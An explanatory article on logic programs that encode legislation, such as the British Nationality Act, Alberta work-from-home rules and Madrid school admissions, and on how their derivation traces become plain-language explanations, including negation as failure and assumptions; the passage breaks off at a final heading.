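# Logic programs that explain legal conclusions step by step, and what their traces show about why a system decided

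## What is a logic program, and how does it reach a legal conclusion?

A logic program is a set of facts and rules from which a computer derives answers to questions. Each rule has the form "conclusion if conditions". Much legislation has the same form, in that a person holds a status or qualifies for a payment if certain things are true. Since the early 1980s, computer scientists have translated statutes into logic programs and run them on the facts of individual cases. Grimmelmann (2022), in *Programming Languages and Law*, counts this among the major lines of research in artificial intelligence and law. A logic program can also record the rules it applied to reach an answer. A trace is that record printed for a reader, in code or in ordinary language. Researchers have proposed traces as explanations for people affected by automated decisions.

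Such people often have good reason to ask for an explanation. In Australia, job seekers must complete set tasks, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments, to keep their income support, and a largely automated computer system supports the penalties for those who don't. Until April 2022, officials who found persistent failures without a reasonable excuse had to reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then gave officials discretion, which required them to consider the person's circumstances first, but nobody updated the computer system. It automatically cancelled 964 people's payments before the responsible department (DEWR) paused such cancellations in July 2024, and the cancellations were unlawful, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The repair has been slow, and DEWR's news page, *Announcements*, carried an update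 in August 2026 on work to return the scheme to lawful administration. In South Africa, the High Court held that the automated vetting of applicants for a relief grant was unconstitutional, and that ruling is now under appeal, according to legal scholar Mark Gaffley in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

Neither of these systems is known for printing derivations. How much a claimant could learn from a derivation depends on how a logic program reaches its answer.

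### Facts, rules and queries

The best-known logic programming language is Prolog. Its programs contain two kinds of statement, facts and rules. *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025), a paper on testing language models with Prolog, defines a fact as a statement that holds unconditionally. For example, "William is the father of Peter" is a fact that relates two individuals. A rule has a conclusion and a list of conditions, as in "P is a parent of X if P is the father of X". The letters are variables that can stand for anyone, but each letter must stand for the same person throughout a rule.

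A query is a question in the same vocabulary. It can have a yes-or-no answer ("Is William a parent of Peter?"), or it can contain a variable ("Who is a parent of Peter?"), and the answer is then the values that make the statement true. For example, SWI-Prolog's small sample program *citizenship with trust* contains a few facts about John, a child born in the United Kingdom in October 2021 to a British mother, and a query for who acquires British citizenship and on what date. The answer that follows from the rules and facts is John and his date of birth.

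A separate piece of software, the Prolog engine, derives conclusions from the program, which contains no list of operations to carry out. The same engine will work on tax rules or airline refunds. It uses backward chaining, reasoning from the query to the conditions that would establish it. The engine first looks for a fact that matches the query. If there is none, it looks for a rule whose conclusion matches, fills in the variables, and treats each of that rule's conditions as a new query, which may lead to further rules. A branch ends when a condition matches a fact. If the engine cannot establish a condition, it backs up and tries another rule with the same conclusion. According to *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986), the engine reads "A if B and C" as a procedure, "to show A, show B and C".

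### Is Peter a British citizen?

Their paper supplies the standard example. Section 1(1) of the British Nationality Act 1981, as Parliament first enacted it, gives British citizenship to a child born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force if, when the child was born, either parent was a British citizen or had settled in the country. "After" here includes the day itself, 1 January 1983, which the Act calls commencement. In near-English, and slightly simplified, the rules look like this:

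```
X acquires British citizenship on date D under section 1(1)
    if X was born in the UK
    and the birth of X took place on D
    and D is not earlier than commencement
    and X has a qualifying parent on D

X has a qualifying parent on D
    if P is a parent of X
    and P is a British citizen on D

X has a qualifying parent on D
    if P is a parent of X
    and P is settled in the UK on D

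P is a parent of X  if P is the father of X
P is a parent of X  if P is the mother of X
```

The "or" in the statute has become two rules with the same conclusion, and satisfying either rule is enough. The last two lines are not in section 1(1). They state common knowledge that the programmer has to write down because the computer lacks it. Sentences like these can also be the program itself, rather than a paraphrase of less readable code. *Logical English for Legal Applications* (Kowalski, Dávila and Calejo, 2021) presents a programming language whose sentences look much like these and are translated into Prolog by a program. The paper's first example uses the same section.

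The facts are that Peter was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983 and that his father, William, was born on 1 March 1952. On 31 December 1982, the day before the Act took effect, William was a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies, a status the Act replaced, and he had the right to live in the country under the Immigration Act 1971. The query is whether Peter is a British citizen on 16 January 1984.

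The engine first finds the general rule that a person is a citizen on a given date if the person is alive then, acquired citizenship on or before that date, and has not lost it in between. Peter is alive. To show that he acquired citizenship, the engine applies the rule for section 1(1) with Peter in place of X. The first two conditions match facts, and the second sets D to 3 May 1983. The third compares two dates, which the computer evaluates directly. The remaining condition is that Peter has a qualifying parent. William is Peter's father and therefore his parent, so the engine must check whether William was a British citizen on 3 May 1983.

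The program must now decide whether Peter's father, William, is a British citizen, the same question it began with for Peter. Section 1(1) doesn't apply to William because he was born three decades too early. The Act has separate rules for six routes to citizenship (birth, adoption, descent, commencement, registration and naturalisation), and the engine tries rules in the order in which the programmer wrote them. William qualifies by commencement. Section 11(1) made British citizens of people who, immediately before the Act came into force, held the older citizenship and had the right to live in the United Kingdom. William met both conditions, and every branch of the reasoning now ends in a fact that was given or calculated.

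```
Peter is a British citizen on 16 January 1984
├── Peter is alive on that date
├── Peter acquired citizenship on 3 May 1983, section 1(1)
│   ├── Peter was born in the UK
│   ├── the birth took place on 3 May 1983
│   ├── 3 May 1983 is not earlier than 1 January 1983
│   └── Peter has a qualifying parent on 3 May 1983
│       ├── William is a parent of Peter
│       │   └── William is the father of Peter
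│       └── William is a British citizen on 3 May 1983
│           └── William acquired citizenship on
│               1 January 1983, section 11(1)
│               ├── he held the older citizenship the day before
│               └── he had the right of abode the day before
└── nothing shows that Peter has lost his citizenship
```

This tree is a derivation, the chain of rule applications that leads from facts to conclusion. For brevity, it omits the checks that William was still alive and still a citizen in May 1983, and that an exception in section 11(2) did not apply to him. It also omits the engine's failed attempts to show that William was a citizen by some other route, because those are part of the search and a derivation contains only the steps that succeeded.

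The conclusion must be true if the rules and the facts are true, but the tree doesn't show whether they are. In the 1983 program, the answer to a condition at the tip of a branch could come from stored data, a calculation, an expert or the user, whom the system questioned as it ran. William's right of abode depends on an earlier statute that the program did not contain, so somebody had to answer yes or no for him, and a wrong yes would have produced the same tree as a correct one.

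### What the 1983 program covered

In July and August 1983, Fariba Sadri, then a student, worked at Imperial College London to translate the first four parts of the Act, along with the definitions and schedules they needed. She translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages without expert legal help. Running the result was harder because the microcomputers of the day had too little memory. By December 1983, a self-contained portion of about 150 rules on the acquisition of citizenship ran on a machine with 128 kilobytes. Sergot and colleagues estimated that the complete Act would need about 500 rules and thought these would fit in 512 kilobytes. When they published in 1986, they had not moved the full version to a larger machine, so a little under a third of the estimated 500 rules had run.

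The Act was a convenient choice because it was fairly self-contained and so new that no court had yet interpreted it. Even so, Sadri translated it by trial and error. Section 1(3) lets certain children register as citizens if they are not already citizens "by virtue of" the two preceding subsections, so the program had to record the section under which somebody was a citizen. The first version of the rule had neither the date nor the section number in its conclusion. Sadri added both because later parts of the Act could not be applied without them, though they are also useful to anyone who reads a trace. Section 47 caused more trouble. It allows a child to become legitimate when the parents marry, and under the Act a man counts as the father of his legitimate children only, so "parent of" had to become "parent of, on a given date" in every rule that used it.

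The team set out to apply written rules mechanically to individual cases, which they contrasted with the "broad and much more difficult problem" of simulating legal reasoning. The program did not interpret vague terms such as "good character", so it could at most report that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program*, an assessment by a research project on computational law, classes the system as a proof of concept. It cautions that only courts and tribunals can settle authoritatively what such terms mean, so an answer that rests on the user's own interpretation may not survive a legal challenge. Kowalski, Sadri and Sergot later received a prize for the paper from Stanford's centre for legal informatics, and Stanford Law School's *New CodeX Prize Awarded to Computational Law Pioneers* describes it as one of the first and best-known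 works in the field.

### Rules that people can read

A neural network trained on past citizenship decisions could also answer the question about Peter. It would turn his details into numbers and pass them through layers of arithmetic governed by its weights, which are also numbers, often billions of them. The weights aren't written by a programmer but set by training, which adjusts them little by little until the network's outputs fit the examples. No single weight stands for "settled in the United Kingdom". With enough work, researchers can recover some of what happens inside such a network. But an immigration lawyer can check in a minute whether the logic program has the condition about parents in section 1(1) right, and can't do the same with the network because it contains no written version of that section.

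A reader can check each rule of a logic program against the Act separately, partly because the rules refer to people, dates and places, whereas conventional code also refers to the changing contents of the computer's memory. This advantage shrinks as the program grows, because the combined effect of the rules becomes harder to foresee even though each one is still easy to read. Sergot and colleagues found that once they had hundreds of rules, even a minor change could force a major restructuring, and whether it did was "largely a matter of luck".

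A readable rule can also be wrong or out of date. The British Nationality Act 1981 now extends section 1(1) to births in certain territories outside the United Kingdom, and a separate subsection covers children of members of the armed forces. A program that still held the 1983 rules would produce valid derivations from them, but it would find no route to citizenship by birth for a soldier's child whose parents were neither citizens nor settled.

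### Three meanings of "why did the system decide this?"

The Australian job seekers were in a similar position, and their case separates two things that a person may want to know.

Asking why a system made a decision can mean asking what computation it ran. The system cancelled the payment because it had a record of persistent failures without a reasonable excuse. If it had been a logic program, it could have printed a short derivation showing this, which would have been an accurate account of the computation. A programmer looking for a fault needs that account.

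A claimant deciding whether to appeal needs to know the legal ground that supports the result. After April 2022, persistent failure without an excuse was no longer enough. An official also had to consider the person's circumstances and choose whether to cancel, and no one had done so. An accurate account of the computation would therefore have given the claimant a reason that was no longer legally sufficient. In Peter's case, the computational reason and the legal ground are the same because the program's rules match the Act and the facts are right, but examples like his can easily suggest that the two always match.

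Asking why a decision was made can also mean asking what made a system other than the logic program act. In 2025 the British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs, suspended Child Benefit for 23,794 claimants after the Home Office compared claimants' details with airline data and flagged these people as possibly living abroad. By April 2026 the authority had confirmed that 59% of them were eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). Some had cancelled a trip at the last moment, and others had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home across the land border. HM Revenue & Customs says that its staff, not a machine, made the decisions. If a logic program had applied the residence rules, it could have correctly derived that a person who no longer lives in the United Kingdom does not qualify. But those rules would not have shown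 why the claimant appeared to have left, because the reason lay in the data matching.

The gap between the explanation and the actual decision process is wider when a neural network or language model makes the decision and someone adds a logic program afterwards to explain it. The program reaches the same outcome from its own rules, and its derivation may be legally sound, but the matching outcome doesn't show that the model reached it in a similar way.

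## How does a derivation become an explanation in ordinary language?

The tree for Peter's citizenship is easy to read because a person worded its lines. The engine's record uses whatever names the programmer chose. Before a claimant can read it, somebody has to decide which steps to print and how to word each one. Programmers have handled this in several ways since the 1980s. In the main ones, a person writes the words in advance and the computer only puts them in order.

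### "Why" and "how"

Sergot and colleagues ran their version of the British Nationality Act on APES, an expert-system shell (general-purpose software that adds a question-and-answer dialogue to a set of rules). Whenever APES prompted for a missing fact, the user could answer or type "why".

Their published dialogue begins with the query about Peter. The user enters his date of birth and confirms that he has not died and that he was born in the United Kingdom. APES then prompts the user to identify his father, and the user types "why". The reply starts with the smallest rule involved, that Peter's father is a parent of Peter, and works outwards. If a parent was a British citizen on 3 May 1983, Peter has a qualifying parent. His place and date of birth already meet the other conditions of section 1(1), so a qualifying parent would give him citizenship at birth, and he would still be a citizen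 in January 1984 unless he had lost it. The user can see how the answer will be used and how much of the case is already settled.

Once the user has named William, APES asks whether he was born in the United Kingdom, whether he was found abandoned as a newborn, and whether he was adopted. It asks about his status on 31 December 1982, which decides the matter, only after these questions, because the rules for the other routes come earlier in the program. Sergot and colleagues knew that the quality of the dialogue depended on the order of the rules, but had put little effort into adjusting that order. A user who typed "why" at the adoption question would have got an accurate reply about a route that turned out not to apply to William.

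The "how" command works in the other direction, from a conclusion down to its support. Typed after the final answer, it prints the general rule that APES used, followed by the conditions as they apply to Peter. In paraphrase, the conditions are:

```
1  Peter is alive on 16 January 1984
2  Peter acquired citizenship on 3 May 1983, section 1(1)
3  16 January 1984 is not earlier than 3 May 1983
4  nothing shows that Peter lost his citizenship in between
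```

Typing "how 2" opens the second line in the same way, and the user can continue down to the facts. Each screen stays short, but the user has to guess which line is worth opening. The weakest point in Peter's case is the unsupported "yes" to the question about William's right of abode, and the user has to make at least four more requests after the first "how" to reach it.

APES had little translating to do, because the programmers had written the conditions as English phrases in the first place.

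### From code to sentences

Many later programs use terser code, which has to be translated into ordinary language. *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) describes how a system called s(CASP) does this. s(CASP) uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming whose results are consistent sets of conclusions, called stable models or answer sets. Most answer set systems first replace every variable with all the values it could take and then search for complete sets. s(CASP) works backwards from a query, as Prolog does, and keeps the successful proof as a justification tree, with each conclusion above the conditions that support it. It also checks that the answer breaks none of the program's constraints, which are statements that certain things cannot be true together.

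A small legal rule shows the steps. *Explainable Legal AI in s(CASP)*, a programmer's account of trying out the system, encodes a pandemic rule from Alberta under which people had to work from home unless their employer needed them on the premises for operational effectiveness. The version here changes the names and adds a rule about who counts as a worker:

```
must_work_from_home(X) :-
    not needed_on_site(X),
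    worker(X).

worker(X) :- employed_by(X, Y).

employed_by(dana, acme).
```

The sign ":-" stands for "if" and a comma between conditions for "and". Capital letters mark variables, so Dana's name has to be in lower case. The word "not" means that the program has found no way to establish the condition. Asked whether Dana must work from home, s(CASP) succeeds, and leaving aside the constraint check and some internal steps, the tree is:

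```
must_work_from_home(dana) :-
    not needed_on_site(dana),
    worker(dana) :-
        employed_by(dana, acme).
```

To put this into English, s(CASP) prints "because" for ":-" and "and" for the comma. It prints "there is no evidence that" for "not". Each remaining item gets a stock phrase, so the first line comes out as "'must_work_from_home' holds (for dana), because". That is readable only to someone who has seen the program. An author can do better by attaching a sentence template to each predicate, which is the name of a property or relation, such as "worker":

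```
#pred must_work_from_home(X) :: '@(X) must work from home'.
#pred needed_on_site(X)      :: '@(X) is needed on site'.
#pred worker(X)              :: '@(X) is a worker'.
#pred employed_by(X, Y)      :: '@(X) works for @(Y)'.
```

s(CASP) puts the value of X where it finds the mark @(X) and copies the rest of the quoted text as it stands:

```
dana must work from home, because
    there is no evidence that dana is needed on site, and
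    dana is a worker, because
        dana works for acme.
```

The explanation omits the phrase about operational effectiveness because the original encoding left it out, and translating the tree can't add a condition missing from the program.

One predicate can have several templates. In a medical program, Arias and colleagues wrote one for patients who are pregnant, another for the stage of a disease and a general one for everything else. s(CASP) uses the first template that fits, so the general one has to come last. The templates can also translate the program itself, with ":-" rendered as "if", so a lawyer can read the rules in English before anyone runs them.

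### How much of the tree to show

A complete tree contains details that no claimant wants, such as the extra rules that s(CASP) generates to prove negated conditions. Arias and colleagues provide three levels of detail. The "long" setting prints everything, including lines like "'rule 1' holds". "Mid" keeps only the predicates that the program's author defined, and "short" keeps only those the author chose to display. At the two lower levels, users can include conditions with "not" by setting another option.

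Whoever chooses the settings decides which grounds a reader can challenge. Suppose whoever wrote Dana's program picks out the conclusion and the fact about her employer. Under those definitions, the short tree in code shows that she must work from home because Acme employs her. Both statements are true, and the second helps support the first. But the tree omits the exception, which is the one thing Dana might want to dispute, for instance because her manager has told her to come in.

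s(CASP) shortens its explanations somewhat at every level. It gives each proof separately, so a user who stops at the first one sees only one way of reaching the conclusion. If Dana had a second employer, the tree would show only one of them. That hardly matters here, but a claimant refused a benefit on two independent grounds could correct the one in the printed explanation, apply again and be refused on the other. When a step supports more than one conclusion, s(CASP) prints its support once and afterwards marks it as already justified, which shortens the text without losing content.

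### What the explanations cost to run

For a realistic test, Arias and colleagues used a program that encodes about 80 pages of rules for treating chronic heart failure and recommends treatments. They asked it to justify giving one patient ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drug. The explanation cites the stage of the disease and the share of blood the heart pumps out at each beat, measured at 0.35. It reports no evidence of pregnancy or of a history of angioedema, a dangerous swelling. It adds that diuretics go with the treatment and that two other drugs were discarded as incompatible with it.

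They ran the same question through xclingo, a tool that explains results from clingo, a widely used answer set solver. Its tree led from the recommendation down to the heart measurement. xclingo does not justify negated conditions, so the tree omitted the contraindications, which a doctor would want to double-check.

The s(CASP) query took 0.34 seconds without an explanation and 6% to 15% longer with one, depending on the settings. In a comparison with xclingo, s(CASP) took 0.35 seconds and xclingo took 1 minute 53 seconds.

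A toy program in the same paper shows why. Bob spends his free time each day at the opera or at home, and he always stays home on Mondays. For the query of when he goes to the opera, s(CASP) returns a single answer, any day except Monday. This answer is a partial model, which contains only what the query needs. clingo computes complete weeks, and with six days undecided there are 2^6 = 64 of them. xclingo has to process them all, and took ten times as long as s(CASP). In the heart program, each treatment irrelevant to the question can be selected or not, which produces 1,024 complete models, whereas s(CASP) needed only one partial model.

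The timings are not strictly comparable, because xclingo justified every selected and discarded treatment in every model, while s(CASP) answered a question about one drug. They also come from one query on one program in 2020, so the ratio of more than 300 to 1 is no guide to other cases. The more useful result is that producing the explanation added so little running time. A public body running a program of this size could hardly cite computing time as a reason not to print one. The test did not measure whether doctors could follow the text.

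Solvers like clingo are still used for legal work. *XAI-LAW* (2026) uses one to derive stable models from encoded legal rules. With such solvers, the tree has to be built after the answer set is found. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (2026) describes a system that first computes the smallest set of assumptions it needs and then builds a tree from them. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) mentions one s(CASP) application that justifies conclusions from ambiguous legal rules, and others in which a language model turns predicates into sentences.

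### A correct step with the wrong sentence

Suppose that the author of Dana's program makes a slip in the first template and writes "may" for "must":

```
#pred must_work_from_home(X) :: '@(X) may work from home'.
```

The rules and facts are the same as before, so the engine builds the same tree in the same steps. The explanation now begins "dana may work from home, because". Dana would reasonably conclude that she had a choice, although the rule puts her under a duty. s(CASP) gives no warning because it handles the quoted text only as a string with a slot in it, and the program would run equally well with any other wording.

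Even careful rule writers can make mistakes of this kind. *An NLG pipeline for a legal expert system* (Listenmaa, Morris and colleagues, 2021) describes software that generates English from L4, a prototype language for drafting laws and contracts, and uses s(CASP) for the reasoning. Rule writers can describe each predicate in English. If they don't, the software uses the predicate's name and assumes that the subject comes first. In the paper's example, the game of rock, paper, scissors, the predicate for winning lists the game before the player for good technical reasons, so without a description the software would print that the game wins the player. That error is obvious, but readers could easily miss two people's names being swapped in "is the guardian of". The paper accepts that the quality of the output depends on what the rule writers put in.

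Arias and colleagues give a subtler example in their own paper. By default, s(CASP) translates a "not" condition about Bob as a lack of evidence that he is at home. Their hand-written template instead says that Bob does not stay at home. This is more natural, but it makes a claim about Bob, while the default wording only reports a failed search for evidence. In a decision about somebody's income, the dispute could be entirely about the difference between "there is no evidence that you applied for work" and "you did not apply for work".

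One safeguard is to print the rules through the same templates and have a lawyer compare them with the statute. Dana's rule would read "X may work from home if", and the lawyer should catch the error. A mismatch doesn't show whether the template or the rule is wrong, and the comparison can also miss errors. Suppose the Act requires a parent to be settled, but the programmer's rule tests whether the parent is resident, and the template prints that test as "is settled". The English version of the rule will match the Act even though the program applies a different test.

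### Writing the rules in English to begin with

Logical English, the language of near-English sentences in which Robert Kowalski and others have rewritten section 1(1), largely closes this gap by using the same words for the rule and for its explanation. Kowalski's stated goal, in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Logic and Practice of Programming (LPOP)* (2022), is a general-purpose computer language that people can read without training in computing, logic or mathematics. Dana's rule might look like this, without the separate step about who counts as a worker:

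```
the templates are:
    *a person* must work from home,
    *a person* is needed on site,
    *a person* works for *a company*.

a person must work from home
    if it is not the case that the person is needed on site
    and the person works for a company.
```

The asterisks mark the slots. "A person" introduces a variable, and "the person" refers back to it. There are no pronouns, because "they" or "it" could refer to more than one thing. A translator matches each sentence in the rule to a template and turns it into a Prolog predicate with a name like "must_work_from_home". Prolog answers the query, and the software uses the same templates to translate the answer and its explanation back into English. In 2021, Kowalski and colleagues still listed explanations in Logical English as a feature to be added. The later version that Kowalski and Dávila describe in *Logical English Demonstration*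 generates them on request.

In this language, the explanation uses the same words as the rule, so the two cannot differ. If an author changed "must" to "may" only in the template, the rule would have no matching template and could not be translated. If the author changed it in both the template and the rule, the program's visible text would read "a person may work from home", and anyone checking it against the regulation could see the error.

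The software still can't interpret any English beyond the words and constructions that Kowalski and Dávila list: the articles, "if", "and", "or", "that", "it is not the case that", and a construction for "all cases in which". Like s(CASP), it assigns no meaning to "must" and "may". It also can't distinguish singular from plural.

Layout matters because indentation shows which conditions belong together. The SWI-Prolog sample program for section 1(1) requires another person to be the child's mother or father, and that person to be a British citizen or settled in the country. If the lines were run together and read by the usual programming convention, in which "and" binds more tightly than "or", being born in the United Kingdom after commencement to any mother would be enough.

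Using a statute's own wording in an explanation doesn't settle what the statute means where it is ambiguous. In the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2023), the Logical English team encode an American rule that exempts gains on the sale of a home if, in the five years before the sale, the taxpayer has owned it and used it as a main residence for periods adding up to two years. They note that this could mean two years of doing both at once, or two years of each at any time within the five. Someone who rented and lived in a house for two years, then bought it, moved out and sold it two years later would pay tax on the gain under the first reading but be exempt under the second. The team adopted the second reading, following an earlier encoding. Their program would print a proof that the seller meets both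 requirements, in words close to those of the statute, without showing the reader that another reading was possible.

Links to the sources help a reader check an explanation. *Integration of Logical English and s(CASP)* (Sartor, Dávila and colleagues, 2022) uses rules on the rights of suspects in European criminal proceedings. In its example, Mario is accused in proceedings conducted in Dutch, which he is not known to understand, and the query is whether he has a right to the translation of an essential document. Links next to the steps of the Logical English explanation lead to the program rule and to the legal text online, so Mario's lawyer can compare the two.

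The same team also converted the rules to s(CASP). Their translator automatically turns each Logical English template into an s(CASP) template, so an author cannot word it differently. The result was harder to read because s(CASP) did not translate predicates that contain other predicates, and the program used one of these to state that a right holds at a certain time. The central statement about Mario's right therefore stayed in code, and Sartor and colleagues concede that an untrained user would struggle with it.

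Writing the rules is also harder than reading them, as Kowalski and his co-authors acknowledge in their tax paper in the volume edited by Borges and colleagues. They add that the drafters of the tax code didn't manage to avoid ambiguity in ordinary English. A department that adopted the language would need people who know the law and can write precise sentences within a narrow grammar.

A well-worded line may still not tell people what they need to know. In Kowalski and Dávila's demonstration, a borrower misses a loan payment, and the lender gives notice. The borrower pays the correct amount and informs the lender within the two days allowed, but gives the wrong payment date. Under the rules as written, the failure has not been cured, so the borrower is in default. A line stating that the borrower did not cure the failure would match the rule word for word, but it would baffle a borrower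 who had paid the correct amount unless the explanation also showed that the date was the problem.

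## How does a trace explain exceptions, missing evidence and discretion?

The borrower in Kowalski and Dávila's demonstration was in default because the program found no proof of a cure. Statutes contain many conditions like this. They state a general rule and then limit it with "unless", "except" or "subject to", sometimes many sections later. Anyone applying the rule must be satisfied that no exception applies, usually without positive proof that each one is absent.

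Peter's father is a case in point. Section 11(1) made William a British citizen "subject to subsection (2)", which withholds citizenship from certain people unless they meet a further condition. Sergot and colleagues gave the exception a rule of its own and added a last condition to the main rule:

```
X acquires British citizenship at commencement, section 11(1)
    if X held the older citizenship immediately before
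    and X had the right of abode immediately before
    and not [section 11(2) prevents X from acquiring it]
```

The "not" here is negation as failure. The engine tries every way of proving the statement in brackets and treats it as false if they all fail, so nobody has to prove that William falls outside section 11(2). This method relies on the closed-world assumption that anything not known or derivable is false. The assumption is reasonable for a railway timetable, since a train that isn't listed probably doesn't run. It is riskier for the facts of somebody's life, because a public body knows only some of them.

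Kowalski, in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (1989), points out that a rule with "if" gives one way to reach a conclusion, while negation as failure treats the program's rules as the only ways. The 1981 Act supports this reading for citizenship, because section 37(4) rules out any Commonwealth citizenship "otherwise than under this Act". But the Act only partly defines "ordinarily resident", so failing to derive that somebody is ordinarily resident is weak evidence that they are not. Kowalski suggested that programmers declare which definitions are complete and that the engine use negation as failure only for those.

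### A child of unknown parents

Suppose that in March 1983 someone finds a newborn girl, Rose, abandoned in Leeds, and nobody ever learns who her parents are. Section 1(2), as Parliament enacted it, covers her. "Unless the contrary is shown", the law treats her as born in the United Kingdom after commencement to a parent who was a British citizen or settled there. Sergot and colleagues first encoded it roughly like this:

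```
X acquires British citizenship on date D, section 1(2)
    if someone found X, an abandoned newborn, in the UK on D
    and D is not earlier than commencement
    and not [X was not born in the UK after commencement]
    and not [X was not born to a qualifying parent]
```

The last two lines each contain two negations. In classical logic they cancel out, so the final line would require proof that Rose had a qualifying parent, which nobody can give. If both are read as negation as failure, the engine searches for a qualifying parent, finds none because it has no record of any parents, and counts "Rose was not born to a qualifying parent" as true. The outer "not" then fails, the rule fails with it, and Rose is not a citizen under section 1(2). The Act is meant to produce the opposite result, since a foundling's parents are usually unknown.

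The two negations have to mean different things. The outer one means that nobody has shown the statement in brackets. The inner one is a claim about the world, that Rose really was born to parents who did not qualify, and it needs evidence of its own. Prolog's only negation was negation as failure, so the team replaced the inner negations with positive statements. "Not born in the UK after commencement" became "born outside the UK" or "born before commencement", either of which somebody might be able to show. For the parents they wrote a new rule:

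```
X was not born to a qualifying parent
    if F is the father of X
    and M is the mother of X
    and F does not qualify
    and M does not qualify
```

If either parent is unknown, this rule fails and Rose is a citizen. The team still needed a way to show that a known parent did not qualify. Deriving this from the Act was impractical because it would have meant ruling out every route to citizenship and settlement. Instead, the program prompted the user for the answer, but only after the user had identified both parents. Sergot and colleagues called this "not entirely satisfactory" but good enough for most practical purposes.

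The faulty and repaired versions use the same evidence about Rose, and both could produce accurate traces. The faulty version's trace could have recorded that there was no evidence she had a qualifying parent, while the repaired version's could record that there was no evidence both her parents were unqualified. To find the error, a reader would have to check which of these gaps in the evidence is decisive under the Act.

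Conclusions that rest on missing evidence can also change when evidence arrives. If Rose's parents came forward and neither had been a citizen or settled, the program would no longer derive that she was a citizen. Sergot and colleagues found nothing in the Act that provided for this. Her trace reflects only the information available on the day of the query, so it should include that date.

### The steps behind a "no"

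When a query fails in Prolog, the answer is just "false". A failed search produces no derivation, so the person who lost gets no explanation. s(CASP) deals with this by creating an opposite for every rule, called its dual, which turns the negative answer into a conclusion with its own conditions.

Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Legal Reasoning with Discretion to Act using s(LAW)*, used duals to explain school admissions in the Madrid region. Their framework, s(LAW), runs on s(CASP). Under their encoding, a pupil may obtain a place at a publicly funded secondary school by meeting a common requirement, such as belonging to a large family, and a specific one, such as having a sibling at the school, as long as no exception applies. The one exception they encoded concerns English:

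```
an exception applies to X
    if X comes from a non-bilingual school
    and X wants to join the Bilingual Section
    and not [X has the required level of English]
```

The required level is a B1 certificate for the first two years of secondary school and B2 for the next two. For the exception to fall away, it is enough that one condition fails, so the dual has a version for each condition:

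```
no exception applies to X
    if not [X comes from a non-bilingual school]

no exception applies to X
    if X comes from a non-bilingual school
    and not [X wants to join the Bilingual Section]

no exception applies to X
    if X comes from a non-bilingual school
    and X wants to join the Bilingual Section
    and X has the required level of English
```

The later versions repeat the conditions that come before the failed one, so no two versions cover the same case. If the law had several exceptions, the program would have to rule out each one this way.

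Student 1 in the paper has a large family, a sibling at the school and a B1 certificate. The explanation of the successful application includes the line "there is no evidence that an exception applies, because" and then lists the student's previous school, wish to join the Bilingual Section and certificate. The stock phrase understates the result, since there is positive proof that the exception does not apply.

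### Refused, admitted and undecided

All six pupils in the test come from non-bilingual schools and want to join the second year of the Bilingual Section. The real procedure awards points when a school has more applicants than places. Arias and colleagues left the points system for later work, so their program doesn't rank the pupils.

Student 2 has a large family and a sibling at the school but no B1 certificate. s(LAW) finds no answer to the query for a place. When the user asks instead whether student 2 does not obtain a place, it prints a tree. The tree shows that the student meets both requirements and traces the refusal to the exception, then to the level of English, and finally to "no evidence" of the certificate. The family can see that everything else is in order. But the tree also includes a line about "the complementary criterion Var0 not equal foreign_student, nor specific_etnia",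 and few parents would guess that this means any extra criterion other than the two named.

In the paper's data, student 2 is known not to have the certificate. s(LAW) has a separate notation for evidence that something is false, but the explanation shows only a lack of evidence. When s(LAW) relies on an unknown fact, it adds a line beginning "it is assumed that". The absence of that line is the only sign that the student is known not to have the certificate, and a family that hasn't seen other explanations could easily overlook it.

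Student 3 has a large family and the certificate, but no sibling at the school and a home in another district. The only way in is force majeure, the legal term for abnormal and unforeseeable events outside a person's control. If a storm made a school unusable, for instance, the authorities could reassign its pupils to another district. The regulations don't list such events in advance, so Arias and colleagues wrote two rules that refer to each other:

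```
there is force majeure      if not [there is no force majeure]
there is no force majeure   if not [there is force majeure]
```

Each statement holds if the other fails, so the program has two consistent models, one with force majeure and one without. Student 3 obtains a place in the model with force majeure. The explanation lists a large family as the common requirement and the school being near the family's home or work as the specific one. It bases the second on force majeure, which is given as holding because "it is assumed". The school is not near, but it is listed as near because the encoding counts force majeure as a way of meeting the proximity requirement and the template repeats the requirement's name. If the user adds to the query that there is no force majeure, the program returns no answer. The paper's results table nevertheless has a plain "yes" for student 3, and the paper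 explains the assumption in its text.

Student 4 lives in the right district and has a sibling at the school, but does not have a large family. Two facts are unknown: whether the household receives a regional minimum-income benefit, which would satisfy the common requirement, and whether the student has a valid B1 certificate. Under the rules, student 4 gets a place only if both are true, so s(LAW) assumes both to derive a place. When queried for a refusal instead, it derives one by assuming that there is no evidence of the benefit.

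The refusal's explanation does not mention the certificate, because the missing benefit is enough to justify a refusal. A family that then sent proof of the benefit could still be refused over English. The favourable result is more useful to them because its model includes both facts they have to prove. Arias and colleagues suggest collecting the models for and against a place and comparing them to find the missing information that could change the result.

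### What an applicant should do next

An applicant needs to know whether a condition has been shown to be false or just hasn't been shown to be true. If the school has evidence that a pupil failed the English exam, the pupil has to retake it or dispute the record. If the school hasn't received a certificate, the family needs to send one. The phrase "there is no evidence that" fits the second case but is misleading in the first, where the school has evidence that the pupil failed.

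An answer that depends on an assumption calls for more caution. Student 3's "yes" depends on a case of force majeure, so the family should find out whether the authorities have actually recognised one before turning down another school. Student 4's family can settle the matter themselves with two documents.

Conditional answers are still useful. The blog post *… and why it matters for Rules as Code* gives the example of advice that a person will owe spousal support if found to be in "a relationship of interdependence". A lawyer can give this advice before anyone knows what the finding will be. But if an official decision depends on an assumption, the explanation should state the assumption beside the result, because a reader who stops at the first line would miss it if it appeared only further down the tree.

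### When the decision-maker has a choice

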